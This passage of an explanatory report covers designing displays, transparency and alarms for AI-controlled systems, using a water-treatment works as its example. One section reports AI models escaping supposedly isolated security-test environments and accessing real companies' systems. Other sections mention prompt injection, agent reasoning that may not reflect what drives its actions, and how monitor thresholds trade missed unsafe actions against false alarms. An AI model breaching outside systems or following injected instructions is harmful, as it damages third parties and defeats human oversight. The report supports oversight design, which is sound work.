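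The mode display correctly read HOLD, and the airspeed indicator was working. But HOLD doesn't specify what the autothrottle is holding, and a pilot could easily assume it means the speed. THR HOLD, a similar label on the older 737, was one of the two take-off indications that most of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's study had failed to predict in full. A label such as "speed not controlled" would have stated the consequence. Rosenkrans describes an experimental Boeing design that similarly replaces mode names with plain descriptions of the flight path, such as CLIMB or LEFT TURN. It needs only seven modes, while a typical airliner has about 25.

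### A test environment that was not isolated

A setting that describes an AI system's environment can also be wrong. The AI company Anthropic tests whether its Claude models can break into computer systems. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, explains that the tests were supposed to run in isolated environments with fictional targets. The staff therefore had reason to believe that a model's actions could not reach a real organisation.

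Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a model reached the internet from an outside partner's test environment, or while interacting with it, and then gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Each incident involved a different organisation. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that a "configuration error" had left the models with internet access.

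The difference came to light because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then searched the records of its 141,006 earlier test runs for signs of internet access. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the search began on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, but the earliest dated from April.

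The commanded state of these environments was "isolated", and a display that repeats the setting would have shown that throughout. A display of the actual state would need a program inside the environment that tries to reach an outside address and reports whether it succeeded, and a separate monitor that watches the traffic during the run. The monitor matters because a correct setting at the start does not guarantee isolation throughout the run. OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability.

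### Checking the display against a state diagram

A designer can find many such problems on paper. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) demonstrates the method with an incident in which Degani was driving. He set the cruise control at 40 miles an hour one rainy night. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at about 60 for some ten miles and forgot that the cruise control was on. He took his foot off the accelerator on the exit ramp, expecting the car to coast slowly to the junction. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over again and the car surged into the junction, which was luckily empty.

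Andre and Degani drew the system as a state diagram, with a box for each state and an arrow for each event that moves the system between states. In one state, the cruise control is switched on but has no speed to maintain. In another, it has a set speed, which the driver is overriding with the accelerator. The switches look the same in both states, and the car has no indicator light. Yet when the driver lifts their foot off the accelerator, the car slows down steadily in the first state, while in the second it slows to 40 and then speeds up again. Even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not tell from the controls which would happen.

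Michael Heymann and Degani developed this approach into a formal method. Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, concentrate on the information an interface contains, leaving its graphics aside, and propose a procedure for generating both interfaces and user manuals. For a small system, a designer can carry out the basic check by hand:

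1. Draw every state of the system and every event that can change it, including timers and sensor readings.
2. Write beside each state exactly what the operator can see, hear or feel, assuming that they remember nothing.
3. Find the states that look alike.
4. Ask whether any event would make those states respond differently in a way that matters to the operator. If so, the display needs repair.

States that look alike and respond alike can share a display, so the check also shows what a designer can leave out of the display. For larger systems, software can search the combinations. Rosenkrans describes how NASA's Langley Research Center and the avionics company Rockwell Collins partially analyzed a simplified flight guidance system. They found hidden modes, operator inputs that the system ignored, and missing feedback about the current mode.

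At the works, ordinary software decides when the AI may command the pumps and for how long. The engineer can draw a complete state diagram of that software, though nobody can draw one of a learned model. The diagram will show whether the AI can apply a dose, but it won't predict which dose the AI will choose.

### Repairing the display at the works

Suppose the first version of the main screen at the works shows the coagulant dose and who set it, but the name of the mode appears only on a settings page. The operator can type in a dose while the AI is acting within limits, but the AI resumes control at its next fifteen-minute calculation. The engineer draws the states and writes down what the main screen shows in each.

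| State | Main screen | At the AI's next calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Advise, after the operator has entered a dose | Dose, "set by operator" | The dose stays as it is |
| Act after approval, after the operator has entered a dose | Dose, "set by operator" | The dose stays unless the operator approves a change |
| Act within limits, with the AI setting the dose | Dose, "set by AI" | The AI may change the dose |
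| Act within limits, after the operator has entered a dose | Dose, "set by operator" | The AI starts moving the dose back towards its own figure |
| Fallback after a cut-off | Dose, "set by fallback" | The dose goes on following the flow |

An operator's entry looks the same in Advise and Act within limits, but it stays in force in Advise and expires in Act within limits. This could cause a mode error on the night of the alarm. The operator tests the river water at the bench, finds it clear and realises that mud has covered the sensor. They type in a lower dose, see "set by operator" on the screen and go out to clean the sensor. A similar entry stayed in force during last week's practice day in Advise, but the system is now in Act within limits. The AI is still reading the muddy sensor, and at the next quarter-hour it begins raising the dose again while the control room is empty.

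The engineer moves the name of the mode next to the dose, where it is always visible. When the operator overrides the AI in Act within limits, the screen now shows "Your dose until 02:15, then AI", and a button beside it, labelled "Keep my dose", switches the system to Advise. If the AI resumes control, the time of the change stays on the screen until the operator clears it. Someone out of the room would miss a brief flash, and Boeing's pilots often missed one even when they were sitting in front of the display.

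Another repair would be to remove the troublesome state by making every entry switch the system to Advise. Sarter and Woods recommend reducing the number and complexity of modes where possible, and this version would be easier to learn. However, if an operator made a small correction and forgot about it, the AI would not control the dose when a flood arrived. The engineer therefore keeps the automatic return, and the button is for when the operator distrusts the AI.

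The engineer also checks where each indication comes from. If the screen shows "Advise" as soon as the operator selects it, the screen is only repeating the command, as the light at Three Mile Island did. The new screen shows "Changing to Advise" until the pump controllers report that they are rejecting the AI's commands. It also shows the dose the system requested beside the dose calculated from a flow meter in the chemical pipe, so a blocked pipe or stopped pump appears as a difference between the two. These indications are reliable as long as nobody has falsified the reports they rely on.

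A display that passes the check contains the information an operator needs to tell the states apart. A tired operator may still miss it, so the repaired screen needs a trial with the people who will use it.

### What an AI status display should show

Most AI systems have more to keep track of than a cruise control. The same model can have different powers from one hour to the next, and its supplier may replace it without changing the screen. A status display should therefore keep these facts in view:

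- Authority: what the AI may do now without asking, the limits on it, and any time at which these will change. At the works, this means the mode and the dose ranges that the pump controllers are enforcing.
- Version: which model and settings are running, and since when. The software should read this from the running system, because a supplier's release schedule shows only what ought to be installed. The 737 pilots' rejected entries show what can happen when several versions are in use and people cannot easily tell them apart.
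- Tools enabled: which equipment, networks, files and accounts the AI can actually reach. For a coding agent, this might include the internet or a company's live database. Where possible, a connection test should supply the answer.
- Age of data: when each sensor last took a reading. The time at which the screen last refreshed is no substitute, since a screen can go on refreshing an old value.
- Tasks under way: what the AI has started but not finished, and what is waiting for approval. At the works, the list includes dose changes whose effects have not yet reached the filters.
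- Health: whether the AI, its sensors and the security monitor are working. Each should send a regular signal, and the display should mark a missing signal with a visible warning, because people are slow to notice that something has disappeared.

These items describe the system's present state, and the AI's planned next action needs a separate display. A short history of mode changes, with the time and cause of each, would help an operator who has just come on shift or returned to the desk. Sarter and Woods suggest history displays for a similar purpose.

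The supplier's engineers will want far more detail, such as the model's internal error measures. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025), written for the control rooms of the Fermilab particle accelerator in the United States, advises designing for operators first and meeting other users' needs through separate tools or optional layers. At the works, the operator's screen would show the version number and installation time, and the technical record would be on another page.

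### The case for physical controls

The controls themselves could also show much of this information. Goedicke and colleagues argue that screens have separated controls from the state of the machines they operate. Their examples include the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, where touchscreen menus hid important steering and throttle settings from the crew. A dedicated switch stays in one place, people can find it by touch, and everyone in the room can see its position.

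Like the light at Three Mile Island, an ordinary switch shows only what somebody last asked for. If software changes the mode, a knob left pointing at Advise shows the wrong mode. Goedicke and colleagues propose controls that the system can move to match its state. For example, a light switch would flip when a timer turned on the lamp. A button might become harder to press when the action is unsafe, or rise from the panel to suggest the next step. Sound engineers already use mixing desks with motorized sliders that move to match the current settings.

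The idea is still a design concept with early prototypes, and Goedicke and colleagues have not yet established that it works better than a good screen. Moving parts can also jam, so a motorised control needs its own check against the system's actual state. For now, the case is stronger for a few ordinary physical controls whose meaning never changes, with lamps that show whether the machine has responded.

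The works could have a three-position knob for the mode, which a motor turns whenever the pump controllers report a change. The cut-off should be a plain switch that only a person can move, because if software could reset it, a fault or an intruder might restore the AI's access to the pumps. Beside the switch, one lamp lights when the pump controllers confirm that they are refusing the AI's commands, and another lights when they are accepting them. If both lamps are dark, the operator knows the indication has failed and goes to read the dials on the pumps.

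## Showing what the AI is about to do, and why

The status display at the works shows that the AI is allowed to raise the coagulant dose without the operator's approval. The operator also needs to know that the AI will raise it again at 2:15, and which reading is causing the increase. Engineers call this openness transparency, but the word has two opposite meanings.

### Automation that people see into, and automation they do not notice

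A buyer who asks only for "transparent" automation could get either of two things, because the word has two opposite meanings. In remote handling and computer networking, technology is transparent when its users do not notice it. For example, someone steering a robot arm from another room should feel that they are handling the object directly. Human-factors engineers usually call automation transparent when the operator can see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) calls the first "seeing through" automation and the second "seeing into" it.

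The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of automation designed to go unnoticed by pilots. Boeing gave an old airframe larger engines, which had to sit further forward and higher on the wing. This made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply and stall. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like earlier 737s, partly because retraining pilots is expensive, so it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicates the wing is meeting the air at too steep an angle.

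MCAS acted during manual flight and had no indicator of its own in the cockpit. Boeing left it out of the flight crew manual and the training for pilots moving from older 737s, and the US Federal Aviation Administration agreed to both omissions. The minutes of a Boeing meeting record a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down unnecessarily. The pilots struggled against it, and both aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

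Boeing had considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure, but the light would not have shown that MCAS was acting. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, points out that MCAS worked as its designers intended and became uncontrollable because its input was unreliable. A light for failures inside MCAS might therefore have stayed off. The crews needed to see that MCAS was moving the stabiliser and which sensor reading it was acting on. Operators need the same information about an AI, because its health indicator may look normal while it follows a muddy sensor or an intruder's false data.

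Nobody knows whether such a display would have saved the two aircraft. Skraaning and his co-authors suggest that hidden automation might have been safe if MCAS had compared several sensors, maintenance had been more dependable and the cockpit had not overloaded the pilots. They also defend hiding some functions. Electronic stability control in a car corrects a skid without telling the driver, who has no time to read an explanation and no need to take over. At the works, the circuit that holds each pump motor at its set speed can also stay hidden, but the operator must be able to see the AI's dosing decisions because he or she may have to override them.

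### The SAT model

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what an automated system should show its operator. Its name is Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency, or SAT. The model has three levels, which correspond to Endsley's perceiving, understanding and foreseeing. On the night of the alarm, the screen at the works might show these lines:

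| SAT level | Content | Line on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current goals and actions | "At 02:15, coagulant goes from 34 to 36 mg per litre, to keep the filtered water clear." |
| 2 | Reasons | "Cloudiness at the intake has doubled since 01:00. With the 01:00 reading, the dose would be 26." |
| 3 | Projected outcome and uncertainty | "Clear water expected at the filters from 04:15. Only one sensor shows the rise. If it is wrong, the dose is 10 too high." |

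The figure of 26 comes from ordinary software, not from the AI's account of itself. The software runs the model again with the older reading and displays the difference. Some learned models are simple enough for people to read directly, but more complex ones need an explanation written afterwards, usually by simplifying. Running the model again shows how much one input matters, though not how the model combines its inputs. Here the whole increase depends on a single sensor, so the operator knows to check that sensor.

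SAT has guided much of the research. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on transparency, eight of which based their displays on SAT. However, Skraaning and colleagues found that researchers applied the model inconsistently. Designers put similar information at different levels, or repeated it at more than one, and displays differed even within the laboratory that developed the model. Two experiments that both claim to test level 3 may therefore be testing different things.

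Task performance improved in some experiments but did not always rise from one level to the next. Where awareness improved, the effects were small. Skraaning and colleagues judged it premature to treat SAT as validated and wanted future tests to include a control condition. Designers can still use the three levels as a checklist of what to consider showing, but adding a level won't necessarily help the operator.

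### Three experiments with nuclear crews

The most realistic evidence comes from three experiments with licensed control-room crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019). Two involved automation of individual parts of the plant, such as controllers that hold a pressure steady and interlocks that block dangerous actions. In the other, an automated agent carried out the procedures for starting up the whole plant.

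| | Component experiments | Start-up experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Extra information | Activity shown beside each component, detailed displays of controllers and programs, verbal messages | Separate displays of the agent's current step, planned actions, alerts and history |
| Crew's job | Run the plant and respond to faults | Watch the agent run the plant and step in when needed |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
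| Awareness | No difference in one experiment, better in the other | No difference |
| Performance | Faster responses, more deviations detected, more goals achieved | No better at achieving goals, fewer deviations detected, fewer checks of system information |

The details of these results come from the review by van de Merwe and colleagues. In the component experiment where awareness improved, the messages explained what equipment had failed and why. But the crews rated their own awareness, and the reviewers note that such ratings may partly measure confidence.

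The start-up experiment is more relevant to AI because the automation pursued a goal through a long series of steps. Crews without the extra displays had to work out what the agent was doing from the plant's readings. Crews with the displays could look up the agent's planned actions but noticed fewer deviations in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays drew attention away from the process, or that watching both the process and the agent was too much for the crews.

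The experiments cannot show which change removed the benefit, because several things changed at once. The agent controlled the whole plant, the crew had a different job, and the information was on separate displays. This was also the 2009 study in which researchers looked for operators who had fallen out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides show that it also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty, and that the operators had no experience of automation that controlled the whole plant. A crew with a year's practice might have used the agent displays better.

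Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about assuming that the benefits of transparency extend to agents. Their experiment also gives a reason to put the AI's next action where the operator is already looking. At the works, the main screen shows the planned dose beside the current dose and the graph of cloudiness, so an operator who glances at the planned dose also sees the river readings that should justify it.

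### Explanations and wrong advice

Most of the other experiments involved simpler tasks. In the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, transparency helped most clearly when people had to accept or reject a proposal. They generally became better at telling good proposals from bad ones, and their workload did not rise. Results were moderately positive when people supervised automation and could step in, and unclear when they only watched. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people who were not experts in the task, and the smallest had ten participants. The studies reported their statistics so differently that the reviewers could not combine the results into a single estimate.

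*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) cites further reviews and meta-analyses that reach a similar conclusion, and reports an experiment with 131 students. On each of 200 simulated missions, a computer aid recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles, and the student accepted the recommendation or chose the other vehicle. The aid was right three-quarters of the time. For half the missions, the screen showed only how the aid weighed speed, fuel and the risk of detection. For the other half, it also showed which conditions, such as rain, the aid had taken into account and their predicted effect on each vehicle. With the fuller display, students judged the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload.

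An average gain in accuracy can hide how often operators reject wrong recommendations, which matters most for security because an intruder may be feeding the AI false readings. A detailed explanation can make a wrong recommendation look well founded. The paper describes two earlier experiments with similar tasks in which fuller explanations helped people accept correct advice more than they helped them reject wrong advice. In another experiment, people given more information rejected wrong advice less often than people given less.

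Displaying the AI's confidence doesn't solve this. Half of the students also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation, and this made no overall difference. When confidence was lower, these students rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, likewise found no benefit from confidence estimates in a simulated task of avoiding collisions at sea. In a separate experiment, they told participants beforehand which features of the situation the aid used, and those participants followed the aid more and performed better. This suggests that some explanation belongs in training, where operators can study it without a deadline. At the works, they could learn that the AI can't detect mud on a sensor.

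Showing people the situation itself may be a better way to help them catch errors. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes research in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several rounds in which the aid was always right, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. Half of the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes. The aid's first failure harmed this group's performance much less than that of the other participants, and the group also answered questions about the traffic more accurately.

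The extra display showed where the aircraft were, so participants could see the second conflict without reading the aid's reasons. Part of the benefit may have come from a better view of altitude, which the standard display lacked. This distinction hardly matters for a security control, because the operator needs some way to find the error when the aid's explanation is wrong.

A full explanation can also make it harder for the operator to think of a different dose. For large coagulant changes at the works, the screen therefore hides the AI's recommended dose and its reasons until the operator has chosen a dose.

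### Agents' plans and stated reasoning

AI agents have made this kind of display common. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Many display the agent's plan, reasoning and actions as a sequence that the user can follow live or read later. Feng and colleagues argue that this helps users notice unsafe behaviour and intervene, but warn that too little detail makes oversight ineffective and too much overwhelms the user. The study analysed the interfaces and did not measure how well users caught mistakes.

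Suppose an engineer at the supplier asks a coding agent to free space on the server that stores the works' records. The agent displays a plan to find temporary files, delete them and check the free space. The engineer reads the plan and sees nothing wrong. The agent then deletes a folder called "temp", which holds the works' river temperature readings.

The plan was too general to reveal the error, because the name of the folder appeared only in the command. An agent can also depart from its plan at any point unless other software enforces it. The agent normally writes the plan before it has looked at the files, then chooses each later step based on what it finds. An attacker can also redirect an agent whose plan was harmless by hiding instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. The developers in Mitchell and colleagues' account who relied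 on an agent's plan were therefore relying on a prediction of what it would do.

An agent's stated reasoning has a related weakness in that it may omit something that affected the choice or give a reason that had little effect. The model generates this reasoning as text, just as it generates a plan or an answer. The text can influence the agent's next steps, so it may contain useful clues, but it is not a direct record of the model's internal calculation. Feng and colleagues say the benefits of visible reasoning depend on whether it matches the agent's actual internal processes. An engineer reading a sensible explanation on the screen usually cannot check whether it does. At the works, running the dosing model again with a different reading provides a partial check, but the effect of one changed input is much harder to interpret when an agent may take a hundred different steps afterwards.

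Some interfaces let users change a plan before or while the agent carries it out. In Cocoa, a research system described by Feng and colleagues, the user can take over individual steps of the agent's workflow. Editing the plan is a good way to correct a misunderstanding early. The engineer might add "do not delete anything in the data folder", or do the deletion personally. But if the edited plan is only more text given to the model, the agent may still misread or ignore it. The change is binding only if separate software removes the agent's permission to delete files in that folder.

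### Showing the actions themselves

A model cannot delete a file by writing about it. It produces a request, and ordinary software carries the request out. That software can record the exact request and hold it long enough to display it, whatever the agent has written about its intentions. The interface should take its main information from there. For the deletion, it could show:

- Action requested: delete the folder "temp" and everything in it.
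- Resources touched: 41,000 files of river temperatures on the works' server, the latest written five minutes ago.
- What can be undone: nothing, because the server has no backup of this folder.

The engineer would probably stop on seeing how new the latest file is, since temporary files left over from an old job should not still be growing. The software gets the file's age from the server, so this check does not rely on the agent's understanding of the folder's contents.

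Some requests reveal little about their effects, such as a request to run a program the agent has just written, which will show only the program's name. The interface then needs to report which files, accounts and network addresses the program uses as it runs, and the system should restrict the program in advance to those it needs. Some actions, such as sending a message, cannot be reversed, so the interface should show an undo button only for actions the software can reverse. It should also show what will happen to an action in progress if the user presses stop. Feng and colleagues point out that the agent might abandon the action immediately or finish the current step, and the user may need a safe way to reverse what it has already done.

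A complete list of requests would soon be as unreadable as a complete record of the agent's reasoning. The software can shorten it by grouping actions that only read ordinary files and listing separately any that change, delete, send or spend something. Reading a password or a customer's records should also be listed separately, because an intruder may only want a copy. Engineers have to write these rules in advance and will sometimes group a harmful action with the ordinary reads, so the user should be able to open any group and see its contents.

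The plan is still useful for comparison. If the interface displays it beside the actions, the software can mark any action that uses a folder, account or address not in the plan. Many of these departures will be harmless, because a good agent changes its approach when it meets an obstacle. To limit false warnings, the engineer can list the permitted resources at the start and have the software mark only actions that use anything else. The river temperatures would then have stood out before the agent deleted them.

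## Designing alarms that operators can act on

Unlike the displays described so far, an alarm has to reach an operator who is looking elsewhere, perhaps while cleaning a sensor or testing a sample, and it interrupts that work. Refineries and chemical plants have decades of experience in limiting these interruptions, and three documents set out their practice. The International Society of Automation's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), usually known as ISA-18.2, is the American standard. The International Electrotechnical Commission adapted it as IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, whose current edition (2022) made only minor technical changes to the previous one. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), which engineers know as EEMUA 191, is the fourth edition of a guide from an association of industrial companies.

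### What deserves an alarm

ISA-18.2 reserves the word "alarm" for a malfunction or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response" from the operator. If the operator can do nothing about a condition, or the response can safely wait until morning, the information should be presented in another way. EEMUA distinguishes alarms from alerts, prompts and events. At the works, an alert might report that the supplier has installed a new version of the model, for the operator to look at when there is time. A prompt would call for a routine step, such as the four-hourly bench test. A dose change within the AI's limits is an event and goes into the log, while the mode and the current dose stay on the status display.

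Engineers apply this rule through alarm rationalisation. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, defines it as reviewing potential alarms against a site's agreed principles, selecting the ones to keep and recording the reason for each. At the works, the team would include an operator, the process engineer and somebody who understands the security monitor. They take each proposed alarm through five steps:

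1. Cause: list what could set the alarm off, including a false reading.
2. Consequence: write down what will happen if nobody responds.
3. Response: name something the operator can do that would prevent or reduce the harm. If there is nothing, reject the alarm.
4. Time available: work out how long the operator has between the alarm and the last moment at which the response will still work.
5. Priority: set it from the severity of the consequence and the time available.

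| Proposed alarm | Possible causes | If nobody responds | Response | Time available | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has raised the coagulant dose four times in an hour, relying on one sensor | Flood, muddy sensor, false data | Cloudy water at the filters | Test the river water at the bench | About 75 minutes | Medium |
| Chlorine flow does not match the requested dose | Blocked pipe, failing pump | Bacteria in the reservoir, or an overdose | Close the reservoir valve, then check the pump | About 35 minutes | High |
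| Security monitor has sent no signal for five minutes | Computer fault, intruder | Unsafe commands go unnoticed | Switch the AI to Advise | Unknown | High |

The fourth step often changes the design. Suppose the engineer had first proposed an alarm on the chlorine reading at the outlet of the contact tank. Water takes forty minutes to reach the outlet, so when this alarm sounded, badly treated water would already be leaving for the reservoir. A flow meter in the chlorine pipe can reveal a blockage within five minutes, which leaves the operator about thirty-five minutes to act. The engineer keeps the outlet alarm as well, because the flow meter cannot detect a chlorine solution that has lost its strength. If the outlet alarm sounds, the operator closes the reservoir valve at once.

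A designer can claim only limited safety for an alarm. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, classes an alarm and the operator's response to it as a safety instrumented system if they are supposed to cut a risk more than tenfold. Such a system has to meet a separate, stricter standard. The designer therefore can't count on an ordinary alarm and one operator to stop 99 faults in 100.

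### How many alarms an operator can handle

Even if each alarm is worth having, there can be too many in total. *Alarm management by numbers*, an article from the equipment supplier Emerson, lists typical targets for one operator and the levels at which a plant should take action. IEC's standard uses the same kinds of measure.

| Measure | Target | Take action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | 1 to 2 | More than 3 |
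| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Alarms active for more than 24 hours | Fewer than 5 on any day | More than 5 |
| Share of alarms with high priority | About 5% | Over 15% |

Earlier editions of EEMUA's guide set a stricter average of less than one alarm every ten minutes, with no more than ten in the first ten minutes of a major upset. The 2024 edition also grades whole systems as overloaded, reactive, stable or robust.

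The average alarm rate can meet its target even when an operator gets too many alarms at once. If the works had sixty alarms in a day, the average would be 0.4 in ten minutes, well inside the target, even if forty of them came in a single burst. Engineers call such a burst an alarm flood. In IChemE's example, a flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. *EEMUA 191 implications of revision 3 on KPIs* therefore describes a second measure, the number of alarms in the worst ten minutes of each day, averaged over a month.

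Alarm rates have to come from the alarm log, because people estimate them poorly. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* reports that one large cruise ship averaged 105 alarms an hour, but its engineering officers had estimated 22.

Much of the excess has simple technical causes. A reading that hovers around its alarm limit will set off the same alarm repeatedly, so engineers add a deadband, a gap between the level that triggers the alarm and the level that clears it. For example, an alarm that sounds when cloudiness rises above 30 units might not clear until the reading falls below 27. Another common cause is a single fault that triggers a chain of alarms. If a power cut stops both dosing pumps, the operator needs one alarm about the power, not separate ones for each pump, flow meter and dose. Software can suppress the others, but somebody must first check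 that doing so will not hide an unrelated fault. EEMUA's guide includes a worked hazard study for this purpose.

### What overload does

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted operations at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and started a fire. Staff shut down most of the plant but kept the catalytic cracking unit running. A valve on that unit was shut although the control system showed it as open, and liquid hydrocarbons built up behind it. About five hours after the storm, liquid overfilled part of the flare system, a corroded pipe broke, and roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

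HSE's 1997 investigation report found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before the explosion, or one every two and a half seconds. This was about twenty-five times the rate at which an alarm flood begins in IChemE's example. Alarm priorities helped little because almost nine in ten of the configured alarms were high priority. The operators had hours to find the blockage, but the alarms that pointed to it were buried among the rest.

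Alarm overload was one of several causes of the accident. HSE's summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, also criticises the lack of screens giving an overview of the process and the attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. With a quarter as many alarms, the crew might still have believed the false valve indication. IChemE's *Milford Haven incident summary* recommends that engineers document the operator's response to each alarm and limit the number of alarms to what one operator can effectively monitor.

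A flood of alarms prevents people from responding. A steady stream of useless alarms can also make them less willing to respond, an effect known as alarm fatigue. Researchers have studied it most in hospitals. In a 2014 study, Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five San Francisco intensive care units for 31 days. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms they checked, 89 per cent were false.

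In a study published in 2015, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses in a children's hospital to see how alarms affected their behaviour. On the general ward, 99 per cent of the alarms about patients' condition needed no action. Nurses reached the bedside more slowly when they had been exposed to more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so busy periods may explain part of the delay, but the pattern fits behaviour reported at sea. According to MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea*, ships' crews silence alarms without acknowledging them or physically bypass the alarm circuits.

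Security operations centres, where analysts examine alerts about possible intrusions, have a similar problem. Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed and interviewed analysts for a 2022 study whose title quotes a complaint of "99% false positives". The analysts explained that for many of these false positives, the software had correctly detected what its rules described, but the cause was legitimate, such as an administrator running an unusual program. Better detection of the same pattern would not remove these alerts, because the software lacks information about the organisation and who is supposed to be doing what.

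Experimental evidence on analysts is more mixed than the complaints suggest. In 2023, Lucas Layman and William Roden asked two groups to classify simulated intrusion alerts, of which 50 per cent were false for one group and 86 per cent for the other. The second group took about 40 per cent longer, and a far larger share of the alerts it judged to be real were false. But the groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they recognised. A short experiment in which people must judge every alert measures the burden of false alarms well, but not whether an analyst in the sixth month of the job would open the alerts at all.

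### Why most alarms about rare events are false

AI adds new sources of alarms, including monitors that are learned models. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner bodies, warns that alarm errors from AI can distract operators and cause unnecessary shutdowns. Even a very good monitor will produce mostly false alarms if the events it is meant to detect are rare enough.

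The monitor at the works checks about 2,000 actions by the AI every day. Of these, 192 set a dose, one for each of the two chemicals every quarter of an hour. The others read sensors, fetch river forecasts and write records. Suppose that one action a day is unsafe, and that the monitor catches 95 per cent of unsafe actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe ones. On an average day it produces:

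- Real alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- False alarms: 1,999 × 0.01 = 19.99
- Share that are real: 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 19.99) = 4.5 per cent

The operators get about 21 alarms a day, and 20 of them are false. The supplier could still truthfully advertise the monitor as 99 per cent accurate, because it judges 99 per cent of actions correctly. People who hear that figure tend to forget how rare unsafe actions are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson showed in 2000 that this fallacy applies to intrusion detection, where the rate of false alarms usually limits a detector's usefulness.

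If the monitor flagged only 0.1 per cent of safe actions, there would be two false alarms a day, and 32 per cent of all alarms would be real. Both this version and the first are far below the load limits, which allow well over a hundred alarms a day. Those limits are set on the assumption that each alarm deserves a response, so a plant can meet them even if nearly all its alarms are false. A ten-minute bench test for each alarm would take three and a half hours a day in the first version and about half an hour in the second.

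False alarms may have an even larger effect on operators' willingness to respond. In a 1995 laboratory experiment, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton interrupted people at another task with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were real, depending on the group. For about nine in ten participants, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were real. If operators at the works did the same, they would respond to one alarm in twenty-two from the first version of the monitor and one in three from the second. The participants could not check whether an alarm was real before responding, and they had little at stake, so these figures are only illustrative.

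In a study published in 2009, Wickens and colleagues examined 495 real-world alerts that warned air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. Of these, 45 per cent were false. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but the researchers found no sign that controllers were ignoring true alerts or reacting to them later. Controllers had often begun to separate the aircraft before the alert sounded. They could see the traffic for themselves and judge each alert against it, which is a strong argument for placing the evidence next to the alarm. The finding cannot safely be applied to a monitor whose alarms are 95 per cent false, or to an operator who cannot see what set off the alarm.

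Most monitors give each action a suspicion score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold is the quickest way to get fewer false alarms, but it also lets more unsafe actions through without an alarm. How many more depends on how the scores are spread. The table below shows the results at the works if the scores for safe and unsafe actions both followed bell curves of the same width. The last column assumes that the share of alarms operators respond to equals the share that are real.

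| Monitor | Alarms a day | Share real | Unsafe actions the monitor misses in a year | Unsafe actions that get a response in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 21 | 4.5% | 18 | 16 |
| Original, higher threshold: catches 81%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 2.8 | 29% | 69 | 85 |
| Original, much higher threshold: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 0.8 | 75% | 146 | 164 |
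| Better monitor: catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 2.9 | 32% | 18 | 112 |

Raising the threshold to reach a rate of 0.1 per cent almost quadruples the number of missed events, from 18 a year to 69. Only a better monitor or better data would achieve that rate without the extra misses. But if operators ignore alarms in proportion to how often they are false, the monitor that misses the most events still leads to the most responses. An operator who checks every alarm would do best with the original threshold. The designer therefore needs to consider both the monitor's accuracy and how operators are observed to respond to its alarms when choosing a threshold.

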